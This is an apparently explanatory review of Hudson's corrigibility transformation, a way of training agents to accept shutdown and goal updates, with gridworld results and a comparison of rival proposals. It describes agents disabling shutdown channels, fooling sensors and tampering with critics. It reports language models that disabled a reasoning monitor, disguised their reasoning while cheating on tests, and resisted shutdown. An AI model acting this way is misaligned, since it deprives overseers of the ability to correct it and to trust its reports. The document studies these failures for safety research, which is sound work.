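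1. **Let the agent refuse updates at no cost.** Each basic action a now comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses any update that arrives during the action, and a₁, which accepts it. The shutdown button becomes a "please shut down" button. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend effort on blocking requests.
2. **Make the goal myopic.** The discount factor becomes zero, and the reward for each action becomes its action-value under the original goal. The agent still takes the same actions, because an agent with the original goal also picks the action with the highest action-value. For now, it also still refuses updates.
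3. **Compute the action-value as if the agent refused.** Both versions of an action now earn the value of the refusing version, so the agent no longer cares whether it refuses or accepts.
4. **Add a constant bonus for accepting.** This breaks the tie.

The resulting reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1].

Here s is the state in which the agent chooses, aᵢ is its choice, and s′ is the state that follows. Q(s, a₀) is the expected return under the original goal from taking the basic action and refusing updates. The term 1[i = 1] equals 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses, and δ is a positive number. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on s′, so the reward doesn't depend on the action's actual outcome.

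Computing Q also requires an assumption about the policy the agent will follow later. Hudson assumes that the agent will follow the best policy for its original goal, including refusing updates, until somebody changes that goal, and will then follow the best policy for the new one. This assumption is essential in the gridworld because the shutdown tile is several steps ahead. If Q were computed as if the agent refused requests during its first step but accepted them afterwards, the direct path would still be worth only 2.5, and the agent would go to the button.

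Hudson's experiment used δ = 8, which gives the following values.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse requests | **24.8** | 24.8 |
| Direct path, accept requests | 2.5 | **32.8** |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Detour to the button, accept requests | 20.2 | 28.2 |

The best plan is now to take the direct path and accept any request. This plan has an expected return of only 2.5 under the agent's original goal, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on that return.

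The table treats each path as a single choice, but the agent chooses one step at a time. After one step towards the button, the best policy for the original goal would be to turn back, since the agent can refuse requests anyway. The detour therefore adds two steps instead of four, so the value of that first step is 0.95⁷ × 32, or 22.3. This is still less than 24.8, so the agent heads straight for the target.

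In theory, any positive δ leads to the same choice. Every basic action has an accepting version, so the bonus doesn't favour one path over another. It also doesn't encourage the agent to provoke requests, because the agent earns it for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives.

An agent may want an update for the sake of its original goal, for example if the update also makes it more capable. Hudson then replaces Q(s, a₀) with the value of refusing or the value of accepting, whichever is higher.

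The transformation doesn't involve deceiving the agent, which can know that it will accept the next request and that its principal will then shut it down. The agent is also able to refuse, so the principal can test predictions about refusal by letting it refuse, at least where this is safe. *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (Hudson, 2025) uses the same construction for monitoring. The agent can override a monitor's report without penalty, but its reward is the return predicted as if it had overridden the report, plus a bonus if it leaves the report alone.

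### What the main theorem guarantees

To define corrigibility exactly, Hudson compares the real environment with an altered one. In the altered environment, updates sent through agreed channels have no effect in some set of states, so the agent keeps its goal there. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions are the same in both environments for any choice of those states. The gridworld agent's original goal is not corrigible by this definition. If the agent cannot refuse requests, its best plan is to take the detour when requests work and the direct path when they don't.

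Hudson's Theorem 3.1 covers every *basic* goal, meaning one whose reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. An agent that is rewarded for reaching a tile has a basic goal, but one that is rewarded for never changing its mind does not. For every basic goal, the theorem establishes two things:

- The transformed goal is corrigible.
- Until the first update request, an agent with the transformed goal can expect as much of the original reward as an agent with the original goal.

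The second result needs a further assumption, Condition 1, which is roughly that the environment responds to the agent's actions the same way whatever the agent's goal. People may break this condition by treating a corrigible agent differently, but Hudson expects that to help the agent, since people are likely to be more willing to cooperate with it.

The proof of corrigibility relies on the agent maximizing only its immediate reward, which depends on what would happen if it refused an update. A refused update has no effect in either environment, so the rewards and the best actions are the same in both.

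The performance comparison assumes that both agents can refuse updates without penalty. The transformed agent can do better than an agent that cannot refuse. In the gridworld, the agent that cannot refuse takes the detour and gets 20.2, while the transformed agent takes the direct path and gets 24.8 if no request arrives. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would earn more of the original reward if updates never took effect. These results apply to agents that already optimise their goals perfectly, so they leave out the cost of training.

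### Interrupting an action

Some actions take a long time, and the principal may want to stop a dangerous one before it finishes. An agent could accept every update between actions and still prefer actions that are hard to interrupt. Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal has no reason to prefer such actions.

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 10 when it finishes washing a floor. If people interrupt half of its attempts, washing the floor is worth 5 on average. Locking the door first might raise this to 9, even after subtracting a penalty for the delay. Under the transformed goal, the robot gets its reward when it chooses to start washing, and the reward equals the value of washing the floor without interruption. Interruptions can't reduce this reward, so locking the door would only waste time.

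Hudson also proves a converse. If the agent has enough different actions available, a goal can be interruptible only if its reward doesn't depend on the action's results, because an agent rewarded for results loses reward when it is interrupted. This is a strong argument for giving the agent a predicted reward instead of waiting to see what happens.

### Agents that the agent creates

A corrigible agent would be of little use if it replaced itself with a more capable agent that resisted updates. The basic transformation doesn't rule this out, so Hudson extends it in two ways.

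The agent can now refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and its reward is calculated as if it refuses them. Otherwise, the agent would value a helper that accepts updates less than one that resists them, because people might change the helper's goal.

A helper that accepts updates might also take more resources to build. Hudson therefore subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, or that might itself create agents that aren't. The penalty must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest action-values. Suppose action-values range from 0 to 32, and building a resistant helper is worth 30 while building a corrigible one is worth 26. With a penalty of 33, building the resistant helper is worth −3, so the agent builds the corrigible one.

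Corrigibility reduces the agent's original reward by 4 points here. The penalty also requires a list of the actions that create resistant agents. Hudson doesn't fully define creating an agent, but suggests that in the short term the list could cover training a neural network on a non-corrigible goal. This would miss an agent that hires an outside company to do the training, or one that writes instructions for an existing model. Hudson has also defended an alternative, which is to treat creating resistant agents as one of many irreversible harms an agent should avoid, along with starting a nuclear war.

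### Paying the reward before the action runs

An agent that learns to care about the reward signal itself may try to tamper with whatever produces it. Suppose the gridworld agent can rewrite its critic to always predict 1,000. If the new critic determined the reward for this action, the reward would be very high.

The transformed reward doesn't depend on the next state, so the training procedure can issue it after the agent chooses an action but before the action runs. The critic therefore scores an attempt to rewrite it before it has been altered. If rewriting takes one step, its score is at most 0.95⁶ × 32, or about 23.5, because it delays reaching the target. The agent could then get 1,000 for its next action, but a myopic agent gives no weight to later rewards. Issuing the reward before the action runs also prevents the belief manipulation that undermines utility indifference.

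Hudson's Theorem 4.1 extends this to agents that have learned a slightly wrong goal. Suppose the agent's learned reward differs from the intended one only in states where its goal has changed. If the agent is myopic and Condition 1 holds, it still has no incentive to change its own goal.

The theorem doesn't cover tampering that the critic correctly predicts will raise the original reward. Suppose a sensor records when the agent reaches the target, and the agent can fool the sensor after two steps. A critic trained on the sensor's readings will assign a value of 0.95² × 32, or 28.9, to fooling it. This is higher than 24.8, so the agent fools the sensor until somebody notices and sends an update.

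### Comparison with other proposals

In the *off-switch game*, a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what the person wants. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the reasoning with a babysitting robot that takes children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother blocks the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot following a fixed program ignores her, but one trying to work out what she wants takes her behaviour as evidence that she doesn't want the trip.

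Such a robot has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks the trip has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the mother and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going regardless is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while letting her decide is worth 6 if she knows which case is true. Hudson objects that the robot must already be trying to maximise her utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. The corrigibility transformation doesn't require this, so it can make an agent with a badly chosen goal accept correction.

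*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an agent, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that is neutral between shorter and longer runs. It chooses as if it couldn't affect how long it will run, so it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. Hudson objects that very unlikely events can then have a large effect on its choices. For example, even if a plan makes a long run almost impossible, the agent gives what would happen in that run as much weight as if it were likely.

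In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead combines five separate goals in a strict order of priority, including deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch and telling the truth, with the agent's task last. This covers more of what people want from a safe agent than Hudson's transformation. However, the designer has to define a goal for each property, whereas Hudson's method discourages ways of blocking updates that would reduce the agent's reward, without anyone having to list them.

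### When blocking updates costs nothing

Under Hudson's argument, the agent has a reason not to block updates only if blocking would reduce what it earns. Suppose two paths reach the target in five steps, and one of them runs over the cable that carries shutdown requests and breaks it. Both paths earn 32.8, so the agent may take either. The goal still counts as corrigible under Hudson's definition because the best actions don't depend on whether updates work. If the path over the cable is one step shorter, it earns 0.95⁴ × 32 + 8, or 34.1, and the agent will take it. The principal then loses the off-switch, even though the agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown.

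Hudson recognises both problems. He recommends building update channels that are hard to disrupt and combining the transformation with methods that make agents avoid side effects. A principal could also use several channels at once, such as a button, a spoken code phrase and a timer, so that an agent is unlikely to disable all of them by accident.

The agent still has a reason to resist anything outside the agreed channels. If the tile on the direct path isn't an agreed channel, the agent can't refuse its requests, and the direct path earns only 2.5 + 8 = 10.5. The detour earns 28.2, so the agent disables the tile. Disabling it is useful if the tile belongs to a thief, but not if it is an emergency switch that someone forgot to register. Hudson also warns that whoever controls the channels could change an agent's goal to serve private interests.

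### When the prediction is wrong

Errors in Q don't affect whether the agent accepts updates. Both versions of an action use the same estimate, so accepting always earns exactly δ more than refusing. But errors can affect which path the agent takes. If the critic values the direct path at 19 instead of 24.8, that path earns 27 and the detour earns 28.2, so the agent takes the detour to disable the requests. A larger δ doesn't help because it adds the same amount to both paths.

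One plausible source of this error is that the critic predicts refusals will sometimes fail. If it gives failure a probability of f, it values the direct path at 24.8 × (1 − 0.9f), which falls below the detour's 20.2 when f is above about 21%. A shorter detour would become attractive at a lower f, so the principal has to honour refusals reliably during training. Hudson also suggests predicting reward on the assumption that the refusal succeeds. This should be safe if refusals nearly always succeed, but if they hardly ever do, the prediction will be about a strange and improbable situation.

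### When the agent learns a different goal

The principal can set the discount factor to zero during training, but the trained agent may still care about later rewards, and the transformed goal would then produce bad behaviour. Suppose the agent adds up its transformed rewards with a discount factor of 0.95. Standing still five steps from the target has a value of 23.5, so with the bonus of 8 the agent receives 31.5 per step. Standing still forever would earn 31.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 630, compared with less than 200 for walking to the target. The agent would also refuse any shutdown request that threatened these rewards, since it would lose only the bonus by refusing.

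Hudson argues that agents are reasonably likely to be myopic by default, because they need some training signal to learn long-term goals. This is plausible for a small network trained from scratch, but less convincing for a language model that has already learned from a lot of text about people with long-term plans. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents also sometimes acted to gain later rewards despite a discount factor of zero.

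It is also unclear whether an agent that learns to accept updates in training will keep accepting them elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference may make corrigibility stable, so that small departures from it correct themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith leaves open whether training produces agents that protect their goals by default. *The Veto Variable* concludes that no existing result settles the question.

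In an online discussion of Hudson's proposal, a critic objected that models don't necessarily pursue the reward their developers use in training. Hudson agreed but replied that a model that isn't pursuing anything has less reason to resist updates. Training on the transformed reward also reinforces accepting updates at every step and never reinforces giving something up to avoid them. This reply is reasonable for current models, but the difficult case is a model that has learned to pursue the wrong goal.

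The same critic questioned Hudson's assumption that an agent judges each action by what that action causes. An agent might instead choose the policy that would earn it the most reward over all the steps at which it could be choosing. Refusing a request would reduce this agent's immediate reward by 8, but a policy of refusing would keep it running to collect later rewards, so it would no longer be myopic in practice. Hudson expects training to select against this kind of reasoning and suggests developers could also train against it directly. He is not confident that this would be robust, and he considers the assumption one of the theory's main limitations.

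### When the update comes too late

An agent that accepts every update can still do serious damage before anyone requests one. Under the transformed goal, the agent has no reason to hide a problem from the principal to avoid an update, but it has no reason to report the problem either. Soares and colleagues' idea of corrigibility includes repairing broken safety measures, which Hudson's definition doesn't require.

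*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether an agent should always avoid causing shutdown requests, since it might be good for the agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. Hudson's agent wouldn't encourage its own shutdown unless its original goal gave it some other reason to.

Shutdown can also cause harm, for example if it stops a self-driving lorry in the fast lane. Hudson suggests dealing with this through the original goal. The principal would have to penalise the lorry for being anywhere that a sudden stop would be dangerous, whether or not it stops. Penalising only crashes caused by shutdown would have no effect, because the agent's reward is based on the assumption that it refuses to shut down, and under that assumption such crashes never happen.

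The critic in the online discussion pointed out that the agent has to learn what happens when it refuses updates, which seems safe only in a simulator. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would need less of this experience, and that training any very capable agent outside a simulator is risky. The second point is weak, because ordinary training doesn't require the principal to let an agent ignore a shutdown request. A better answer is that refusing and accepting have the same outcome when no request arrives. In the gridworld, one in ten direct runs reaches the target without a request, and those runs provide evidence about the value of refusing without the agent actually refusing.

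## Training an agent on predicted reward: procedure and results

Hudson's transformed goal rewards each action with Q(s, a₀), the return the agent could expect if it refused updates. In a real environment nobody knows this value, so a critic has to learn it while the actor learns from the critic. Hudson gives an algorithm for this, and tests the goal in two gridworlds and, much more loosely, on language models.

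### The training loop

1. In each state, the actor picks an action at random, according to its current probabilities. The action includes a choice to accept or refuse updates.
2. If the agent refuses, no training happens yet. If it accepts, the procedure first trains the network on every step stored since the last acceptance, as described in steps 3 to 5.
3. For each stored step, the procedure samples at least two actions that the actor might take in the state that followed. The critic predicts the return from the refusing version of each. This prediction is the action's reward, plus the bonus δ if the sampled action accepts updates.
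4. The procedure averages these rewards. It makes actions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The procedure also trains the critic in the usual way, on the reward the agent actually received plus the discounted value of the next state, leaving out the bonus.
6. The agent carries out the action from step 1, the procedure stores the result, and the loop starts again.

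The reward from the environment trains only the critic. The actor learns from predictions, including predictions about actions it never carries out.

The procedure adjusts the network only when the agent accepts an update, because the adjustment is itself an update. In a forum post, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson explains that any training during an episode must go through an agreed channel, since the agent could otherwise gain by avoiding training. If the agent refuses an adjustment, the procedure can save it until the agent next accepts an update.

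The size of δ affects the order in which the agent learns things. Suppose each path is a single choice and the actor is equally likely to choose any of the four plans in the gridworld.

| Plan | Reward with δ = 8 | Compared with average | Reward with δ = 1 | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, accept | 32.8 | +6.3 | 25.8 | +2.8 |
| Detour, accept | 28.2 | +1.7 | 21.2 | −1.8 |
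| Direct path, refuse | 24.8 | −1.7 | 24.8 | +1.8 |
| Detour, refuse | 20.2 | −6.3 | 20.2 | −2.8 |

With δ = 8, training at first encourages the detour as long as the agent accepts updates. Once the agent nearly always accepts, the average rises to about 30.5, which puts the detour below average, and training begins to remove it. With δ = 1, the agent learns to take the direct path before it learns to accept updates. Hudson suggests always sampling both versions of an action together, so that every training step favours accepting.

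The pseudocode is simplified, and anyone implementing it would have to change it. As written, it never trains on the last step of an episode, when the gridworld agent earns its reward of 32, because it empties the store before the agent gets another chance to accept. It also uses one critic, although Hudson recommends scoring two against each other. For language models, which have far too many possible actions to compare, Hudson suggests estimating the value of the situation just before and just after the model writes out an action.

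### Learning what refusal is worth

An agent that has learned to accept updates seldom refuses them, so most of the evidence about refusal comes from runs in which no update request arrives and the agent's choice has no effect.

When the agent accepts a shutdown, the rest of the run is missing. Hudson's post proposes using the critic's prediction for refusing at that point in its place. If the gridworld agent shuts down three steps from the target, training treats the rest of the run as worth the predicted 27.4 instead of zero. This stops accepted shutdowns from lowering the estimate, but it can't correct the critic if the 27.4 is wrong.

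Runs without requests can also bias the critic's predictions if people send requests for a reason. Suppose half of a cleaning robot's attempts go well and earn 10, the other half go badly and earn nothing, and a supervisor stops 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, 60 finish without a request, including all 50 good ones. Those 60 earn 8.3 on average, but a robot that refused every request would average only 5. The gridworld avoids this problem because its tiles trigger requests at random. A real supervisor is more like the hockey player in the earlier example, whose choices depend on facts that aren't in the records.

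The agent therefore has to refuse some real requests. In the appendix, Hudson suggests that an agent that has chosen to accept could still refuse with some small probability. (The appendix gives this rule for a₀, the refusing action, but it only makes sense for a₁.) The appendix doesn't specify this probability or how it should change during training, and the pseudocode omits this step. In the forum post, Hudson says some refusal is necessary to make the critic more accurate and to teach the model that it really can refuse. He conjectures that the share of refusals could fall to zero over time, so the chance that an acceptance takes effect would rise towards 100%.

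He also suggests drawing each refusal independently, so that repeating an important request makes it more likely to get through. If 5% of acceptances fail, three requests in a row will all fail about once in 8,000 tries. That may be tolerable for a routine correction, but for an emergency stop it would be better to collect the refusals in a simulator. Reducing refusals to zero also has a drawback, because the critic stops getting direct evidence about refusal while the agent may still be changing.

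### Accepting shutdown in a gridworld

Hudson's first experiment extends the gridworld used so far. The agent has to pass two tiles, each of which triggers a shutdown with 90% probability and has a button that disables it. One tile is an agreed channel for shutdown requests, which the agent can refuse, while the other is not an agreed channel and its shutdowns can't be refused. The intended behaviour is to disable only the tile that isn't an agreed channel, walk to the target, and accept any shutdown request from the agreed channel.

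Hudson compared five kinds of training. One used the ordinary reward, two added a reward for shutting down on request (2 in one, 128 in the other), one removed the option to refuse, and one used the transformed goal with δ = 8. For each, he trained 64 agents from different random starting points. Each agent first trained on 512 episodes that followed good routes, some going straight to the target and some visiting buttons first. It then trained on 1,024 episodes of its own behaviour.

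The table shows how the trained agents behaved in two versions of the environment. The first figure in each cell is for the version with both tiles on, and the second is for the version with only the agreed tile on.

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the agreed tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% / 8% | 78% / 86% | 11% / 0% |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 6% / 8% | 78% / 84% | 11% / 0% |
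| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 9% / 9% | 75% / 83% | 11% / 0% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 63% / 80% |
| Transformed goal | **89% / 92%** | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

Requests came only 90% of the time, so 89% and 92% are about as high as the acceptance rate could be. Every transformed agent that didn't shut down reached the target. All 64 transformed agents also reached the target when the agreed tile was off, which meant that no agreed request could arrive.

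Most of the agents that couldn't refuse requests disabled the agreed tile, much as the theory predicts. Agents trained on the transformed goal almost never took the detour to disable it. This comparison, the most informative in the experiment, shows that forcing an agent to accept requests doesn't stop it from preventing them.

The comparison with the reward of 128 is weaker evidence about incentives. Stepping onto the agreed tile and accepting was worth at least 0.9 × 128, or about 115, while reaching the target was worth at most 32. These agents should have accepted every request, and even stepped back onto the tile if none came. They mostly refused, so they hadn't learned which choice earned them more reward. One likely reason is that the practice episodes contained only refusals, so an agent could discover the reward of 128 only by accepting during a real request. The transformed goal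 gives its bonus for every accepting action, which makes acceptance much easier to learn. That is a practical advantage, but longer training might have changed the other agents' behaviour.

### Accepting a new goal

In the second experiment, an agent collects fruit and earns a reward of 1 for each piece, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking a supervised piece triggers an update request with 90% probability. If the agent accepts, it is replaced by a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The agent should pick fruit without regard to supervision and accept any update request.

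All agents started from a network that Hudson had trained for about 131,000 episodes without update requests. Each then trained for about 16,000 more episodes under one of five arrangements like those in the first experiment, with rewards of 1 and 64 for accepting an update and δ = 2 for the transformed goal. Hudson repeated this 32 times and tested each agent in 1,024 random environments. The table shows how often an agent accepted an update within 32 steps.

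| Training | Fruit on 60% of tiles | Fruit on 40% | Fruit on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Reward of 1 for an update | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Unable to refuse | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Reward of 64 for an update | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Transformed goal | **98%** | **98%** | **95%** |

The large reward does nearly as well as the transformation where fruit is plentiful, but falls behind where it is scarce. Hudson attributes the shortfall to agents rarely encountering the reward in training. His significance tests compare each method only with ordinary training, so they don't directly test the difference between the two methods.

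The paper's description of this experiment doesn't always match its tables. It says the agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid *unsupervised* fruit, but in the richest environment they picked 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits and only 0.33 supervised ones. They were avoiding supervised fruit, as the theory predicts. They also picked about a third less ripe fruit than ordinary agents. The paper says half the fruit was ripe, and each unripe kind made up a quarter. But ordinary agents, which had no reason to prefer any kind, picked 8.09 ripe, 7.87 unsupervised and 7.82 supervised fruits, which suggests all three kinds were equally common.

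More importantly, Hudson writes that the transformed agents picked fruit without considering supervision, but the reported figures don't match this. In the richest environment, they picked an average of 1.09 supervised fruits and 0.43 unsupervised unripe ones. These averages apparently include only fruit picked before the update. The two kinds were equally common, so an agent that ignored supervision should have picked roughly equal numbers. Agents with the large reward had almost the same figures, 1.07 and 0.40. Either both kinds of agent tended to pick supervised fruit, or the fruit was counted in a way the paper doesn't explain.

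Hudson also compared each agent's action probabilities with those of a policy trained without update requests. The transformed agents did best, with the closest match. The large-reward agents differed most from that policy when they stood next to a ripe fruit, because they often ignored it to look for supervised fruit. Elsewhere, Hudson writes that these agents did not learn to ignore ripe fruit and head for supervised fruit. Both statements could be true if the agents often passed up ripe fruit but weren't good at finding supervised fruit, which would fit their lower update rate where fruit was scarce.

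The evidence that transformed agents accept updates is strong in both gridworlds. The evidence that they otherwise behave as if updates didn't exist is good in the first gridworld and mixed in the second.

### How much the gridworlds can show

These environments made it unusually easy to learn the value of refusal. In every practice episode in the first, an agent refused requests and followed a good route. In the second, the network learned about fruit in a world without requests, where refusing and accepting are the same. A principal training a capable agent outside a simulator would have far fewer examples like these, and the critic would have to generalise from them.

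The practice episodes also showed the agents where the buttons were and what each button did. The experiments therefore don't test whether training on predicted reward prevents an agent from using a way of blocking updates that it discovers later. Hudson's main argument for the method is that the designer doesn't have to list ways of blocking updates in advance.

Both experiments also lack a useful control: an agent trained on the critic's prediction for *accepting* updates, plus the same bonus. In the first gridworld, such an agent should value the direct path at 2.5 + 8 = 10.5 and the detour at 28.2, and so go to the button. If it did, that would show that the good behaviour came from predicting reward for refusing updates rather than from the frequent bonus. The agents that couldn't refuse are close to this control, but they learned from received reward.

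### Telling language models to pursue the goal

Hudson's third experiment involved no training. He gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) 64 coding problems each, with tests that no correct solution could pass. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the model could switch the monitor off.

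The ordinary prompt gave the model the goal of passing the tests without getting caught. The transformed prompt told the model to act as though it would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The first two columns below are averages over the three models. The last column is for Kimi-K2.5, the only model that often tried to disguise its reasoning.

| Prompt | Disabled the monitor | Cheated successfully | Disguised its reasoning |
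|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal, no off-switch | not possible | 92% | 42% |
| Ordinary goal, off-switch | 73% | 87% | 47% |
| Transformed goal, off-switch | 1% | 92% | 0.2% |

The rate may have fallen from 73% to 1% simply because the models obeyed the transformed prompt, which explicitly tells them not to disable the monitor. To rule this out, Hudson would have needed another group with the ordinary goal and a plain instruction to leave the monitor on.

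A plain instruction might have worked as well as Hudson's prompt on some models and much worse on others, judging by an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In that experiment, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

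The figures for disguised reasoning are more interesting, because the transformed prompt doesn't directly forbid disguise. A model that acts as though the monitor will be off has no reason to hide anything, so the fall to 0.2% fits the theory. But under the ordinary goal, Kimi-K2.5 disabled the monitor 87.5% of the time when it could, and still disguised its reasoning about as often as when it had no off-switch. According to the theory, a free way to escape the monitor should have removed the reason for disguise. (The prompt did suggest that disguise could help, which may have outweighed this.)

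The experiment shows that these models can follow a description of the transformed goal. No model predicted its reward or was trained on such predictions, so we can't tell from the results whether training on elicited predictions would work.

### An experiment that would close the gap

Hudson's paper appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Nobody seems to have published a replication or trained a language model on this reward. In his forum post, Hudson wrote that he wasn't sure how to design an experiment with language models, but it would probably involve coding tasks with many steps. He worried that language models were too poor at long tasks to detect opportunities to resist updates.

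Newer models do sometimes refuse to stop. *ShutdownMod* inserts shutdown requests into partly completed tasks and gives the agent a way to verify that a request comes from its trusted operator. On a set of computer terminal tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time with verification and 47.5% of the time without it. Researchers can train this model because its weights are public, and these rates leave plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply only 0.3% of the time with verification, so training it could show little benefit.

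The closest precedent is *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with a rival reward intended to make agents neutral between shorter and longer runs. Both models scored at or near the maximum for neutrality and usefulness on tasks held out of training, which shows that researchers can fine-tune language models on a reward designed for shutdown.

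However, their usefulness score measures an agent only against what it could achieve in a run of the same length. Thorstad points out that a neutral agent will often choose a short run even when a longer one would let it collect far more reward. Hudson claims that his method avoids this loss, so an experiment comparing the two methods should measure the total reward from the original task.

A convincing test could work like this:

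1. Set up coding tasks in a sandbox, where shutdown requests arrive at random. Give the agent a free way to refuse them and a more costly way to stop them from arriving.
2. Train a critic to predict the task reward from each action if the agent refuses, and check its predictions against runs in which the agent really does refuse.
3. Fine-tune copies of one model on the ordinary reward, the transformed reward, and the control reward based on predictions for accepting. Give a further copy the ordinary reward and a plain instruction to accept shutdown.
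4. Test all of them on new tasks, with ways of blocking requests that never appeared in training. Measure how often they block or refuse requests, and how much task reward they earn when no request arrives.

The new tasks in the last step are essential. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to behave well in dilemmas similar to those in a test of misaligned behaviour. Its score on the test improved, but its behaviour in separate automated audits did not.

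The test should also include requests to stop that come from outside the agreed channels, since a model that stops for anyone would otherwise get a perfect score. *ShutdownMod* plants such requests in files the agent reads. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored genuine requests but also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. In many of its refusals of genuine requests on the terminal tasks, Qwen described the request as suspicious, and it seldom used the verification tool. Training might therefore reduce its refusals just by making it less suspicious, and testing with planted requests would show whether this had happened.

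## Keeping the target reliable while an agent optimises it

Training can make an initially accurate critic inaccurate. The actor searches for actions with high predicted return, and some of those predictions are too high. The return that the critic should predict also changes as the actor's policy changes. Finally, the critic's predictions influence the data it learns from next, and some kinds of data may stop arriving.

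### Why the best-looking action disappoints

A critic with no bias towards any action still overrates, on average, the one that the actor chooses, because the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the critic's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten errors is about 1.54 on average, so the critic overrates the chosen action by that much. With a hundred actions, the average is about 2.51.

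This could undo the corrigibility transformation. In the gridworld, the direct path is worth 24.8 and the detour to disable shutdown requests is worth 20.2. Suppose a more capable agent can think of 1,000 ways to block requests, each worth 20.2, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest of their predicted values will be about 20.2 + 2 × 3.24 = 26.7, so the agent will block requests even if the critic predicts the direct path's value correctly. A critic that keeps learning will correct the mistake only after the agent has tried that way of blocking requests, and it may still overvalue some of the other 999.

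When actions differ in true value, part of a high prediction is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for normally distributed values and errors:

expected true value above average = predicted value above average × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If V is 4 and E is 1, an action predicted to be 5 above average is really 4 above average, on average.

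In practice, optimising the prediction can do harm. This formula doesn't capture that possibility, because it implies that a higher prediction always means a higher expected true value. Optimisation would then bring less than predicted, but never do harm.

### Overoptimisation in language models

*Overoptimisation* means raising predicted reward past the point where true reward levels off or starts to fall. Gao and colleagues measured it using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's score, which first rose and then fell.

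They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is zero for the original policy and grows as the trained policy's outputs become less like the original's. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. This gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

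d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. So if keeping the best of 32 answers gives the highest true reward, keeping the best of 60,000 gives no gain at all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

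For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

True reward can fall because prediction errors are often larger and less random for behaviour unlike the training data. For example, Li and colleagues' frozen critic underrated long solutions, and a model trained on its raw scores stopped reasoning.

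Newer models still overoptimise. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A copy of the original model graded each model's outputs, while a stronger Claude model acted as the expert, whose scores were treated as the truth. The expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At their peak, Qwen had made only 8% of the improvement it could make when trained directly on the expert's scores, and Haiku had made 39%.

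Ye and Benton also tracked how well the grader's scores correlated with the expert's. In some later rounds of training, the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was still positive. A principal who checks only that predictions correlate with outcomes can therefore miss overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

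σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between responses, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the gain can't exceed 3.9σ. With a million, the limit rises only to 5.4σ.

The proof doesn't depend on how the reward model uses the data, so a better training method can't remove this limit. Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted pattern on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. They conclude that K should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, because faster growth risks overoptimisation.

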